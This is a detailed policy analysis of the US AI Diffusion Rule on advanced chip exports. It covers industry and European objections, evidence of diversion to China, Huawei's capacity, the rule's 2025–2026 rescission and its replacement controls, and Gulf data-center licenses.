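According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Tougher US AI chip-export rules concern EU* (2025), the White House justified the rule by citing the dangers of powerful AI "in the wrong hands," such as weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance. These dangers explain a ban on sales to China, but to justify limiting sales to Poland, officials also had to argue that Chinese buyers were getting chips through third countries and that the United States should influence where companies built the largest data centers.

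Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, defended both claims at length in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, filed on April 29, 2025. It argued that Chinese firms were rapidly setting up shell companies in third countries, taking advantage of American agencies' limited staff and poor coordination. If only sales to known risks need a license, officials may learn about a shell company only after it has passed on its chips. A worldwide license requirement makes a large buyer identify itself before it receives the chips.

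Anthropic's other main argument was economic. The United States had developed solar panels and lithium batteries and then lost most of their production to China. Foreign governments were offering energy and investment to attract data centers, and Anthropic warned that within three to five years Americans could depend on computing power abroad. It argued that chips and electrical equipment were too scarce for companies to build at full speed both at home and overseas.

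Anthropic had an interest in this outcome because it needs huge amounts of computing power and does not sell chips to foreign buyers. The argument also does little to justify the country groups. Data centers in Germany and Poland are both offshore, yet the rule limited only those in Poland. The Universal authorization's 50 percent limit for American companies addressed the concern about offshoring much more directly.

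Anthropic opposed even a temporary pause of the diffusion rule. It cited reports that Chinese firms had ordered $16 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips before the United States restricted them in April 2025, and it expected similar stockpiling through third countries if BIS delayed the rule. But it wanted BIS to let countries with strong data center security and export controls move to a better group, and to lower the limit for small orders.

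Anthropic also proposed a condition for countries with a high risk of smuggling. Before such a country could host more than 50,000 chips from American companies, its government would have to agree to align its export controls with those of the United States, act against smuggling and remote access from China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. BIS required no such agreement for Universal holders. Under Anthropic's proposal, Microsoft might have had to wait for a host government's agreement even after BIS had approved Microsoft.

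Researchers disagreed about whether broad country groups were sensible. RAND, in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), supported the premise that the number of chips matters. It expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but argued that the United States would keep an advantage because it had far more computing power. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned in May that replacing a general framework with separate deals would require dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions, which BIS did not have the staff to handle. It expected either lopsided deals or a backlog that unintentionally stopped exports.

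Brookings, another Washington think tank, called the limits on the middle group "byzantine" and argued that they would create an artificial worldwide shortage of computing power. It counted about 150 countries in the group, more than the 120 in most accounts. Its figure fits the regulation better, because the other two groups contained about 40 of the world's roughly 195 countries.

The authorizations partly addressed both concerns, because they spared BIS from reviewing each shipment and let approved companies exceed the country allocation. But both benefits depended on BIS processing the applications quickly. If it could not, the backlog that concerned the Carnegie Endowment would have formed at the review committee instead.

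### Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft

Nvidia, which earned more abroad than in the United States, rejected the rule outright. According to Fortune (2025), the company got 17 percent of its revenue from China and had lobbied against the rule along with Oracle and Microsoft. In its January statement, Nvidia argued that the rule would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and would control technology already common in gaming computers.

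Nvidia's claim about gaming computers was mostly wrong, because BIS treated gaming cards leniently. Nvidia's better argument was that the United States had gained its lead by selling widely and competing, and that officials would weaken American companies if they tried to manage the world market.

VEU status would have protected Nvidia's sales to the largest customers, but it would have done less for sales to a company that wanted, for example, 5,000 chips in one year. That company would have exceeded the limit for small orders but might have found the security conditions for VEU status too expensive. Without VEU status, it would have needed a license and a share of its country's allocation.

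Oracle made a more detailed case a week before BIS released the rule. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025), an Oracle executive vice president, argued that AI had become an ordinary part of cloud services, used to detect fraud or run business software, and that most of this work posed no danger. He called fears of diversion "unfounded" because cloud companies closely monitored chips that earned them money. He also argued that data centers large enough to train the leading models used too much power to be hidden, so BIS should find out who controlled those few sites and who their customers were, and leave the rest alone.

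This system would have been much simpler and might have worked for chips owned by American cloud companies. It would have worked less well against smugglers, who can collect chips from many ordinary buyers and assemble them in China. Inspecting the largest data centers in India or Malaysia would not reveal those chips.

The Universal authorization was based on a trust in American cloud companies that Glueck shared, but he objected to its conditions. He wrote that thousands of commercial data centers did not meet the FedRAMP High security standard and had no reason to. Universal status would therefore have ended Oracle's need for licenses, but Oracle would still have objected to the security rules and the location limits.

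Some of his other objections did not apply to the published rule. He expected companies to have 60 days to comply, but they had 120. He also wrote that country caps would make the exception for small orders almost useless, but the published rule gave each buyer its own annual limit for these orders, which did not count toward the country's cap. His claim that the rule would shrink American firms' chip market by 80 percent is implausible as an estimate of sales, because most of the world's AI computing power was already in the United States, where the rule did not cap purchases.

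In February, Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* endorsed the security standards and the restrictions on use, the part of the rule that Oracle disliked most, but called for an end to the numerical caps and the middle group. It argued that customers in that group's countries had to be confident that they could buy more computing power as their businesses grew. A bank, for example, will hesitate to build its services on a cloud provider that may be unable to expand in its country.

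The Universal authorization would have helped Microsoft considerably in Poland, one of the examples it gave. The company had just announced a $700 million expansion there and planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure worldwide that year, more than half of it in the United States. The Polish project was therefore less than 1 percent of one year's spending. If Microsoft's chips were distributed roughly in line with its spending, it would have had ample room under the 7 percent limit.

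The authorization would have let Microsoft carry out its current plans, but it would not have given Microsoft's Polish customers the long-term assurance that the company said customers wanted. Microsoft would have decided how to divide its 25 percent share among all the middle-group countries, and BIS could have changed the limits or revoked Microsoft's status.

### Why the European Commission objected

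The groups divided the European Union (EU), whose members share a single market and a common trade policy. Ten members were in the allied group. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists the 17 that were not: all 11 members in Central and Eastern Europe, along with Austria, Cyprus, Greece, Luxembourg, Malta and Portugal.

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, objected through its technology and trade officials on the day BIS released the rule. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* argued that the EU should be able to buy advanced chips without limits because Europe cooperated closely with the United States on security and offered it "an economic opportunity." The Baltic governments made a narrower complaint in *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*,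 published by Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and damage to their national AI industries.

A German company can normally send equipment to its Polish subsidiary without export formalities. Under the diffusion rule, sending advanced chips from Germany to Poland would have been a reexport to the middle group, so the company would have needed a US license, an exception or VEU status. A Polish company would have faced restrictions even in Germany because of its headquarters, so it and a German company could have had neighboring data centers in Frankfurt but different rights to buy chips for them.

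The problem was more a lack of flexibility than a shortage across the EU. The 17 excluded members had a combined allocation of 850,000 H100 equivalents through 2027 but could not pool it, so any chips that Malta did not need would not have been available to a developer in Warsaw.

VEU status would have increased the supply of chips to the 17 restricted EU countries, but the rule would still have treated companies differently depending on which EU country they were based in. A German company with Universal status could have built in all 17 under one approval, within the location limits. A Polish competitor would have needed a separate National authorization for each EU country where it wanted a large site. The Polish government would also have had to reach an arrangement with Washington, although Poland conducts its trade policy through the EU.

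The Commission had a strong case on this point. BIS had selected allies partly for their measures against diversion, but it did not explain what Portugal or Poland lacked that Spain or Italy had. It published no assessment of how well each EU member enforced export controls, so the excluded governments had little idea what to improve. Members' records can differ because they enforce the controls through their own national authorities, which could be a reason to treat them differently. But if some members enforced the controls poorly, BIS could have set conditions for the whole EU and given the Commission time to meet them.

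### Poland, Switzerland, Israel and India

Microsoft listed Poland, Switzerland, Israel and India among the friendly countries that the rule had put in the second tier. It reported that Poland's leaders were asking why their country was in that tier while the Trump administration was pressing Europe to buy more American goods. The four countries had very different reasons to be unhappy, partly because each got the same allocation, which would meet much more of a small country's needs.

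| Country | Approximate population (millions) | Allocation per million people (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 9 | 5,600 |
| Israel | 10 | 5,000 |
| Poland | 37 | 1,400 |
| India | 1,400 | 36 |

The allocation was fairly generous to Switzerland and Israel relative to their populations. A company based in either country was more likely to be hindered by the licensing procedure than by the size of the allocation, or by the location of its headquarters if it wanted to build in France or Germany. The National authorization would have met its need for chips but confirmed that BIS considered it less trustworthy than its French and German competitors.

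Poland could reasonably complain about being placed in the middle group. It was a member of NATO and depended on the United States for its defense. American cloud companies could have met most of its demand through the Universal authorization, and Polish companies could have applied for National status, but Poland could still ask why the United States trusted it with American weapons and capped its access to American chips. If the United States was worried about smuggling, the Polish government could have given it assurances and doubled the country's allocation, but Poland would still have been in the middle group.

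India had the strongest complaint about the size of its allocation. Its allocation per person was about 1/150 of Switzerland's, too little to support a large AI industry on ordinary licenses. The National authorization offered the most to India, because approved companies' quotas came on top of the national allocation. But India's government would have had to agree to terms with Washington and accept American reviews of those companies' owners, suppliers and customers.

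### Whether chips reached China through third countries

The best evidence of diversion came from Nvidia, which had denied it most firmly. On December 3, 2026, the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). Huang had long maintained that the company's most advanced chips were not reaching China this way. His admission carries weight because it was against Nvidia's commercial interest.

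Huang also discussed Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he learned in 2024 of a US government investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to examine some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centers, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The case shows that officials had a specific reason for concern when Glueck called fears of diversion unfounded, though it does not prove that Megaspeed smuggled anything, and the company denies wrongdoing.

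He was right that American cloud companies had good reasons to keep track of their chips, and nothing in Huang's account suggests that they diverted any. Nvidia sells many of its chips to companies that build them into computers, and Huang told senators that Nvidia could not control how the chips moved through the supply chain after that. The risk of diversion therefore depends heavily on the final buyer, and a country group is only a rough guide to that risk.

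Not all of the earlier cases listed in Anthropic's submission support its argument. One involved a woman who had hidden about 200 processors under a fake pregnancy belly, but these were Intel chips for personal computers, which would be of little use for training AI. Another involved 53,000 chips worth $12 million that went to China through a South Korean company between 2020 and 2023. That is about $226 per chip, roughly a hundredth of the price of an H100. The route also ran through South Korea, which was in the allied group that the rule treated as safe.

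In the most relevant case, according to Anthropic, Singapore prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. At $25,000 per chip, that sum would buy at most 15,600 H100s, and fewer after paying for the rest of each server. Anthropic also cited a press report of smuggling operations that regularly handled deals worth more than $100 million. At the same price per chip, a $100 million deal would buy up to about 4,000 H100s.

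The diffusion rule would have made deals of this size harder to hide. A single buyer could have received only about 1,700 H100s a year under the exception for small orders, so a buyer seeking 15,600 would have needed a license or VEU status. To avoid both, the smugglers would have had to split the order among at least ten apparently unrelated companies. Anthropic wanted a lower limit because smugglers could have tried this. If BIS had lowered the limit to 500, the smugglers would have needed at least 32 companies, but more universities and ordinary businesses would have needed licenses too.

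VEU status would have provided a stronger check on a company like Megaspeed. If a Singaporean operator with National status had refused to let officials see some of its chips, BIS could have revoked the status. Without that status, the operator could have bought large quantities only through licenses, which also required officials to review the transaction. This supports requiring large buyers outside China to obtain approval, but not giving a Polish company a lower limit than a German one without evidence about either.

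Remote access to the chips is a problem as well as their diversion. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

The authorizations only partly addressed remote access to chips by Chinese companies. The ban on renting chips to these companies for training controlled models did not cover smaller training runs, and only National holders had to name their customers. The country groups were even less useful against remote access, since a developer in Beijing can connect to a data center in either Texas or Malaysia.

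The evidence therefore shows that diversion through third countries was a real problem, but not how many chips it involved. Huang gave no total, and the value of a few cases is a poor guide to the schemes that officials did not find. The scale matters because the limits also burdened lawful buyers. Losing 10,000 chips a year would hardly justify caps on about 150 countries, but losing several hundred thousand might.

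### Whether refused buyers could have turned to Chinese suppliers

Microsoft argued that countries in the middle group would look elsewhere for AI infrastructure and that China would benefit, as it had when Huawei and other Chinese firms spread their 5G mobile network equipment. Glueck (2024) had made the same prediction before the rule came out, writing in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* that the plan would "cede most of the world's advanced AI implementations to China." Chinese companies would have needed enough chips to sell for this to happen.

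Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, was far from having enough chips in 2026. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei would make about 1.5 million AI chips that year, compared with Nvidia's 6 million. Because Huawei's newest chips each have about one-seventh the performance of Nvidia's B300, Somala and Bye conclude that Huawei would produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

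If the roughly 150 countries in the middle group had each used an allocation of 50,000 H100 equivalents, they would have received 7.5 million through 2027. Huawei's newest chip performs about half as well as an H100, so the company's entire 2026 production of 1.5 million chips would equal 750,000 H100s. Even if Huawei had exported all of them, it could have replaced only a tenth of the American chips that the rule allowed under ordinary licenses, and VEU holders could have bought many more American chips.

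The shortage is also visible in Huawei's own data centers. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia had the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate is based on how much power the site's computers could use, judged from the number of cooling units in satellite images, and on which chips probably filled the buildings, judged from chip sales. The site was one of China's largest AI data centers, but it had only about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

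By the central estimate, Huawei's site had less computing power in late 2026 than a single National holder could have installed in India by the end of 2025. Huawei could hardly have offered as much, so an operator that wanted a large site had a strong reason to meet the American conditions.

Demand in China left even less for foreign buyers. Huawei's Ascend 910C had sold out there by August 2026 (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). In October, *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reported that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, had described supply as far below domestic demand. He had no plan for a full expansion abroad. Price quotes for one of Huawei's newer chips had risen by 20 to 50 percent in two months.

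*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported the change of plan in September. A few days earlier, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (The Straits Times, 2026) described Huawei as exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. Both reports can be true, because a company can supply a few foreign projects even if it cannot serve the whole market. An order of 20,000 chips would be just over 1 percent of Huawei's annual production but could matter a great deal to one government.

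Critics could answer that they were worried about the long term. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia through 2030, partly because other American export controls keep the best chipmaking equipment out of China. Huawei's limited supply of fast memory is another obstacle. Epoch AI estimates in its full report that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

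The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, is more pessimistic about Huawei, arguing that a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring the company to half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Somala and Bye's ratio of 25 to 1, under which a hundredfold increase would take Huawei well past Nvidia's 2026 level. Somala and Bye's estimate is safer to rely on because they explain how they combined chip numbers and performance, and a 25-to-1 gap still undermines the prediction of a Chinese takeover.

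This evidence is much stronger for the years to 2030 than for the market after that. The comparison with 5G is also partly valid, since customers who build their software around one supplier find it expensive to change. Nvidia warned investors in August 2026 that its exclusion from most of the Chinese data center market was helping rivals gain customers and developers, according to Huxiu. But under the diffusion rule, Nvidia could still have sold chips to countries in the middle group, in larger quantities than Huawei could supply.

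The buyers most likely to turn to Huawei were those that could not obtain VEU status, for example because they had Chinese investors or Huawei equipment in their networks. The authorizations could also have forced some buyers to choose between Huawei and Nvidia. An operator in Malaysia that installed Huawei's most powerful AI chips for one government project might have broken the supplier conditions and lost access to Nvidia chips for a much larger site.

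## The May 2025 rescission and what lapsed

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the diffusion rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and that its officials would not enforce it in the meantime. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal agencies' rules, until November 19, 2026, when BIS formally rescinded it but kept a few of its provisions.

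### What BIS announced

BIS's press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status." Microsoft had made a similar complaint in February. In a statement quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one. BIS gave no estimate of the costs, and the press release did not mention the Universal and National authorizations, which could have spared large buyers much of the licensing burden.

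BIS announced that it planned to publish a regulation repealing the diffusion rule, and later a replacement. It also announced that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, had instructed its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime. Only the instruction had an immediate effect, and it did not change the regulations. To change them, BIS would have to publish an amendment in the *Federal Register*.

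BIS was inconsistent about how far the rescission had progressed. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) points out that the web version of the press release said the department had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said it had "initiated" one. Commerce later told GAO it had meant that it was starting a rulemaking process. A company that read only the headline could easily have concluded that the rule had already been rescinded.

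### The guidance on Chinese chips and diversion

BIS issued three guidance documents the same day, on Chinese AI chips, the use of American chips to train AI models, and diversion (Akin, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025). Guidance explains how an agency interprets its existing rules and cannot create a new license requirement, so none of the three replaced the limits that BIS had stopped enforcing.

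The document on Chinese chips applied General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to buy, sell, move, use or service an item while knowing that it is connected with a violation of the export rules. BIS reasoned that factories had probably used American technology without the necessary license to make the most advanced Chinese chips, including some in Huawei's Ascend line. Anyone who used the chips could therefore be breaking American law too. Possible penalties included fines, imprisonment and the loss of export privileges, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm.

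Crowell & Moring (2025) summarized this guidance as saying that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violates US export controls, but the press release on BIS's website refers only to "the risks" of using Chinese chips. For a company outside the United States, the first version amounts to a ban and the second to a warning to find out how the chips were made.

The diffusion rule's condition on Huawei chips had mattered only to companies that wanted VEU status, but the guidance applied to every buyer, including operators that had never applied to BIS. The threat of a ban on receiving American goods was still much weaker against a company that did not need them.

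The policy statement on training rested on catch-all controls (Reed Smith, 2025). These require a license for an otherwise permitted transaction if the seller knows that the buyer will put the item to a prohibited use, such as developing weapons of mass destruction. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, saw the guidance as a narrower effort aimed at China. The guidance did not stop Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad for ordinary purposes. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

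The third document advised American companies on protecting their supply chains from diversion. Like the other two, it depended on what a company knew or could find out. A National holder would have had to send BIS its customers' names twice a year, while a seller following the guidance had to judge for itself whether a customer looked suspicious.

### Eighteen months as an unenforced law

BIS took much longer to repeal the rule than the announcement had suggested. It first formally stated its intent in the government's spring 2025 agenda of planned regulations, which said that BIS would "rescind portions" of the rule and issue a more streamlined framework. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) quotes the entry and reports that BIS sent a final rule to the White House budget office for review on February 26, 2026, and had withdrawn it by March 13.

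In its regulatory plan for 2026, BIS expected to formally rescind the rule by the end of the fiscal year, September 30, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). It did not do so by that date. In August 2026, the copy of the regulations in CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* still contained the security conditions for Universal and National holders.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress and GAO before they take effect, and gives Congress 60 days to reject them under special procedures. Commerce argued that the announcement was only a first step and that it told the public how officials would use their discretion.

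GAO accepted half of this argument in its decision of May 12, 2026. It agreed that the planned rescission was not yet a final action, because Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to carry it out. But it found that the instruction not to enforce the rule was final. That instruction applied to every company, had no end date, and set aside duties that the regulations still imposed.

GAO contrasted this with a student loan program in which the Education Department temporarily stopped reporting late payers to credit bureaus. Those borrowers still owed their payments and interest kept accruing, so their obligations had not changed. Commerce was acting as though the diffusion rule no longer existed. GAO therefore concluded that the non-enforcement policy was a rule, and that Commerce had to submit it to Congress before it could take effect.

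GAO cannot force a department to submit a rule, and its decision did not restart enforcement. The decision still mattered to exporters because it confirmed that the diffusion rule was legally in effect. The law firm Pillsbury advised companies to assess their exposure, since the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation.

Suppose a supplier sent 5,000 H100s to a Polish company in September 2025. The shipment was well above the annual limit of about 1,700 for small orders, so it formally required a license. BIS had promised not to enforce that requirement, but the government could still bring a case until September 2030, when a different president would be in office. Pillsbury also warned of complications under General Prohibition 10. A company that later serviced or resold the chips might have to ask whether the original shipment had been lawful.

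The practical risk was probably small, because punishing a supplier for relying on the government's own public statement would be hard to defend in court. But a bank financing a data center for several years might still have wanted legal advice. The formal rescission removed the risk for shipments from November 19, 2026, but did not by itself settle the status of earlier ones.

### The older license requirements

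The January 2025 diffusion rule had moved an older license requirement from the section of the regulations on end uses to the section on regional stability (Holland & Knight, 2026). This requirement, in force since November 17, 2023, covered companies based in the embargoed group. BIS wanted to keep it and so could not ignore everything the rule had changed. Once BIS stopped enforcing the rule, companies asked whether the requirement had lapsed too.

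On May 31, 2026, more than a year after the announcement, BIS issued guidance confirming that the 2023 license requirement still applied wherever the buyer was located, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). A Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, still needed a license for H100s. This was the most important restriction to survive. Until the guidance came out, sellers had to work out for themselves which parts of an unenforced rule they had to obey.

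A license requirement for the Gulf states also dated from 2023, and its validity was also in question because the diffusion rule had absorbed it into the worldwide requirement. BIS evidently still considered it valid, since its July 2026 list of American companies that could receive chips in the United Arab Emirates without a license would otherwise have been pointless. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS restored the earlier requirements for three country groups in November 2026, including Country Group D:4, which contains Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

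Sales to China also continued to require a license, but in January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips bound for China and Macau with case-by-case review. BIS still enforced the restrictions on China but not the cap on Poland, which remained in the regulations.

### The formal rescission and its exceptions

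BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule through the last of four measures in its interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This ended the worldwide license requirement and the diffusion rule's other changes, except for two provisions that BIS kept. Morrison Foerster therefore describes the rescission as the removal of "most" of the rule.

*Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter article, gives the most detailed list of what BIS deleted, including the exceptions for allied buyers and small orders, the list of allied countries, the control on model weights, and the Data Center VEU framework. The table combines these accounts with the regulations' status before November 2026.

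| Provision | May 2025 to November 18, 2026 | From November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide license requirement | Unenforced | Lapsed |
| Country allocations | Unenforced | Lapsed |
| Universal and National authorizations | In the regulations, with no known holder | Lapsed |
| Location percentages for Universal holders | Unenforced | Lapsed |
| Quarterly limits for National holders | Unenforced | Lapsed |
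| Holders' security and reporting duties | Unenforced | Lapsed |
| Exceptions for allied buyers and small orders | Mostly unnecessary | Lapsed |
| Control on model weights | Unenforced | Lapsed |
| Exception for companies that make or store chips | Unclear | In force |
| Worldwide reach over foreign-made chips | Unclear | In force |
| 2023 requirement for companies based in the embargoed group | In force | In force |
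| 2023 requirement for the Gulf and certain other countries | In force in practice | In force |

Most of the rule's limits lost their purpose when BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide license requirement. For example, the country allocations had no effect on buyers who no longer needed licenses. In May 2025, an Indian company that wanted 100,000 H100s could order them without VEU status, a share of India's allocation or an arrangement between governments.

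The location percentages, the quarterly limits, and the conditions on guards, staff vetting and suppliers applied only to companies with VEU status. An American cloud company did not need the authorization in India, so it could put 15 percent of its chips there, more than twice the Universal limit for one country. The main security standards were due to take effect on January 15, 2026, but no company was known to hold the authorization.

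Some country groups remained in use. BIS still used the list of countries under an arms embargo, and the 2023 controls still distinguished the Gulf from countries such as Poland and India. But the difference between the allied and middle groups, which had divided the European Union, no longer determined who could buy chips.

BIS kept two technical but important provisions. One is the exception that protects chip supply chains, and the other is a change to the foreign direct product rules that extended US jurisdiction over foreign-made chips to every destination. BIS's new controls on data centers abroad depend on that wider jurisdiction. Whether a shipment of these chips needs a license still depends on the buyer, the destination and how the buyer will use them.

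### Whether the 2024 program came back

The diffusion rule had rewritten the 2024 Data Center VEU. With its May 2025 announcement, BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule but did not put the 2024 text back into the regulations. An operator in the United Arab Emirates still needed licenses and could have benefited from the older program, whose text had no limit on the number of chips.

BIS could have treated the 2024 program as still available, as it did with the 2023 license requirement, but there is no sign that it did. A seller can obey an old license requirement without the government's help, but an operator needed the review committee's approval before it could use the Data Center VEU. If Gayed's list is right, the November 2026 rule removed the framework instead of restoring the 2024 version. The original VEU program for companies in China and India was separate.

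### Whether any company held either status

No company is known to have received the Universal or National authorization. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), BIS would have named approved National holders in a supplement to the regulations. BIS was also supposed to list Universal holders' data centers. It did not publish applications, so some companies may have applied without the public knowing.

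The timing made approvals unlikely. Companies could apply from January 13, 2025, and BIS had promised to decide complete Universal applications within 30 days. But the Trump administration took office on January 20, and companies knew it might change or drop the rule. Even a company that received Universal status immediately would have had to give 180 days' notice before its first shipment to a new data center, so it could not have sent chips there before July 12, two months after BIS stopped enforcing the rule.

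National applicants had no such notice period, but those from the middle group needed an arrangement between governments. Most buyers outside the Gulf also had good reason to wait, because they could keep importing chips without a license until May 15. The absence of known holders is therefore weak evidence of whether companies would have accepted the location limits or security conditions if BIS had kept the rule.

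### Controls on customers and on five countries

The November 2026 rule did not replace the authorizations. BIS introduced new controls based on who uses the computing power and which countries have a high risk of diversion. Unusually, the agency said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule (BIS (2026)).

The first new control applies to data centers anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in the embargoed group. A seller needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide such companies with more than 12 million TPP. That is only about 760 H100 equivalents:

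12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760.

At 40 percent of full speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the diffusion rule's threshold for a controlled model. The new limit therefore covers much more than the training of the most advanced models. It also applies when a customer runs finished models on the chips. Under the authorizations, a holder could have rented thousands of chips to a Chinese company to train or run models, as long as the customer did not train a controlled model or break another rule on use.

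BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show people. It otherwise reviews license applications case by case. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to linked data centers as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work among them. A Chinese developer could apparently still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators.

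The control also applies if a data center changes its customers after receiving the chips. Operators that already provided more than the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Otherwise BIS may restrict their future purchases. The law firm calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, which is understandable because the agency long held that remote access was not an export.

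The second new control requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS chose these countries because it saw a higher risk of diversion there, and it can add others. It exempted companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States if the sellers report the shipments. According to Gayed, the first monthly reporting period starts on December 1, 2026.

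An American company that had 1,000,000 H100 equivalents and Universal status could have placed up to 70,000 in Malaysia. Under the new rule, it can place any number there without a license, but it needs one to rent more than the threshold to Chinese customers. It does not have to build anything in the United States to offset its Malaysian chips.

A Malaysian company is worse off than it would have been with National status, which would have let it install up to 320,000 H100 equivalents by 2027 under a standing approval. It now needs licenses for its purchases. A British company in Malaysia also needs licenses, though it could have applied for the Universal authorization under the diffusion rule. In these five countries, the new rule favors American cloud companies more openly than the old one did.

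Most other countries gained from the change. Companies in Poland and India need no license for ordinary purchases and face no cap on how much they can buy. BIS had criticized the diffusion rule for downgrading dozens of countries, but it kept the power to downgrade individual countries. It warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face new license requirements, import restrictions or a lower status under US export controls.

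The new controls took effect on publication, but BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could still revise them. Morrison Foerster suggested that companies consider commenting on the computing threshold and the method of counting linked data centers.

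## Gulf data centers approved after the rescission

Operators in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) still needed licenses for advanced chips after May 2025 because BIS kept enforcing its 2023 requirement there. The AI Diffusion Rule had placed both countries in its middle group, and their largest projects were big enough that they would have needed VEU status. The approvals these operators received from September 2025 onward are therefore the closest available comparison with the two authorizations. The approved quantities are mostly known, but the government published almost none of the conditions.

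### Microsoft's licenses

On November 3, 2025, Microsoft announced that its spending in the UAE would total $15.2 billion from 2023 through 2029. It also disclosed that licenses from the Biden administration had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, in the country. In September 2025, the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, which Microsoft would ship as GB300s.

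The new licenses covered far fewer Nvidia chips than the 60,000-plus reported in Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025), because Microsoft's figure was the equivalent of 60,400 A100s and the licensed GB300s are much faster. An A100 performs 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. A GB300 has about 60,000 TPP, or 12 times as much, so about 5,000 GB300s would equal 60,400 A100s. Microsoft did not explain its conversion. If it compared the chips' speeds with 8-bit numbers, a GB300 would equal about seven A100s, and the licenses would cover about 8,400 GB300s.

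The September licenses therefore allowed between 302 million and 503 million TPP. A National holder could have had up to 1,266 million TPP in the UAE that quarter, so Microsoft would have used at most 40 percent of the quota, or 48 percent with its older chips included. Its new chips would also have fit within the UAE's allocation for ordinary licenses, taking up between 38 and 64 percent of it.

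Microsoft could also have applied for the Universal authorization, which would have capped the UAE at 7 percent of its computing power. It gave no worldwide total in its announcement, so the UAE's share is unknown. To stay within the limit, it would have needed between about 370,000 and 550,000 H100 equivalents worldwide, which it probably had. Microsoft put its capital spending in the UAE from 2023 through 2025 at just over $4.6 billion, less than 6 percent of the $80 billion it had planned to spend on AI infrastructure worldwide in a single year. This comparison is rough because some of the UAE spending went to ordinary cloud services.

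Microsoft said it received the first licenses because of its work to meet their cybersecurity and national security conditions. It said the second set of licenses was based on "updated and stringent" safeguards but did not describe them.

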